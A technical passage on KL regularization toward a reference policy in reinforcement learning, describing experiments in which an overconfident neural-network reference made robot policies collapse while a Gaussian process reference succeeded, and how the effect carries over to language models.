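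To test this, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's mean, which achieved 60% of the best performance, and lowered only its variance from 0.01 to 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL and the gradients exploded, and the policy learned less or collapsed. Still smaller variances caused numerical overflow. In a second test, a simulated hand had to open a door. All the references shared a mean that succeeded about 80% of the time by itself. When neural networks supplied the variance, the trained policy succeeded at most 20% of the time. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

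The neural-network references in these tests failed even with a minimum variance of about 0.01, and averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse. A minimum variance stops the overflow, but it still leaves the reference equally confident in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which a cautious predictor is so uncertain in new situations that it allows actions people would never take.

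Language models choose among a finite set of tokens, so the effect should be milder for them. The penalty for choosing a token grows logarithmically as its probability under the reference falls, so making a token a thousand times less likely adds 6.9 nats. For the robots, the penalty grows with 1/σ_0². An overconfident reference can still keep a language model from moving away from a wrong answer. Squaring the reference's probabilities and rescaling them would turn a 1,000-to-1 preference for a wrong answer into a million to 1, doubling the reward gap needed to cancel it.
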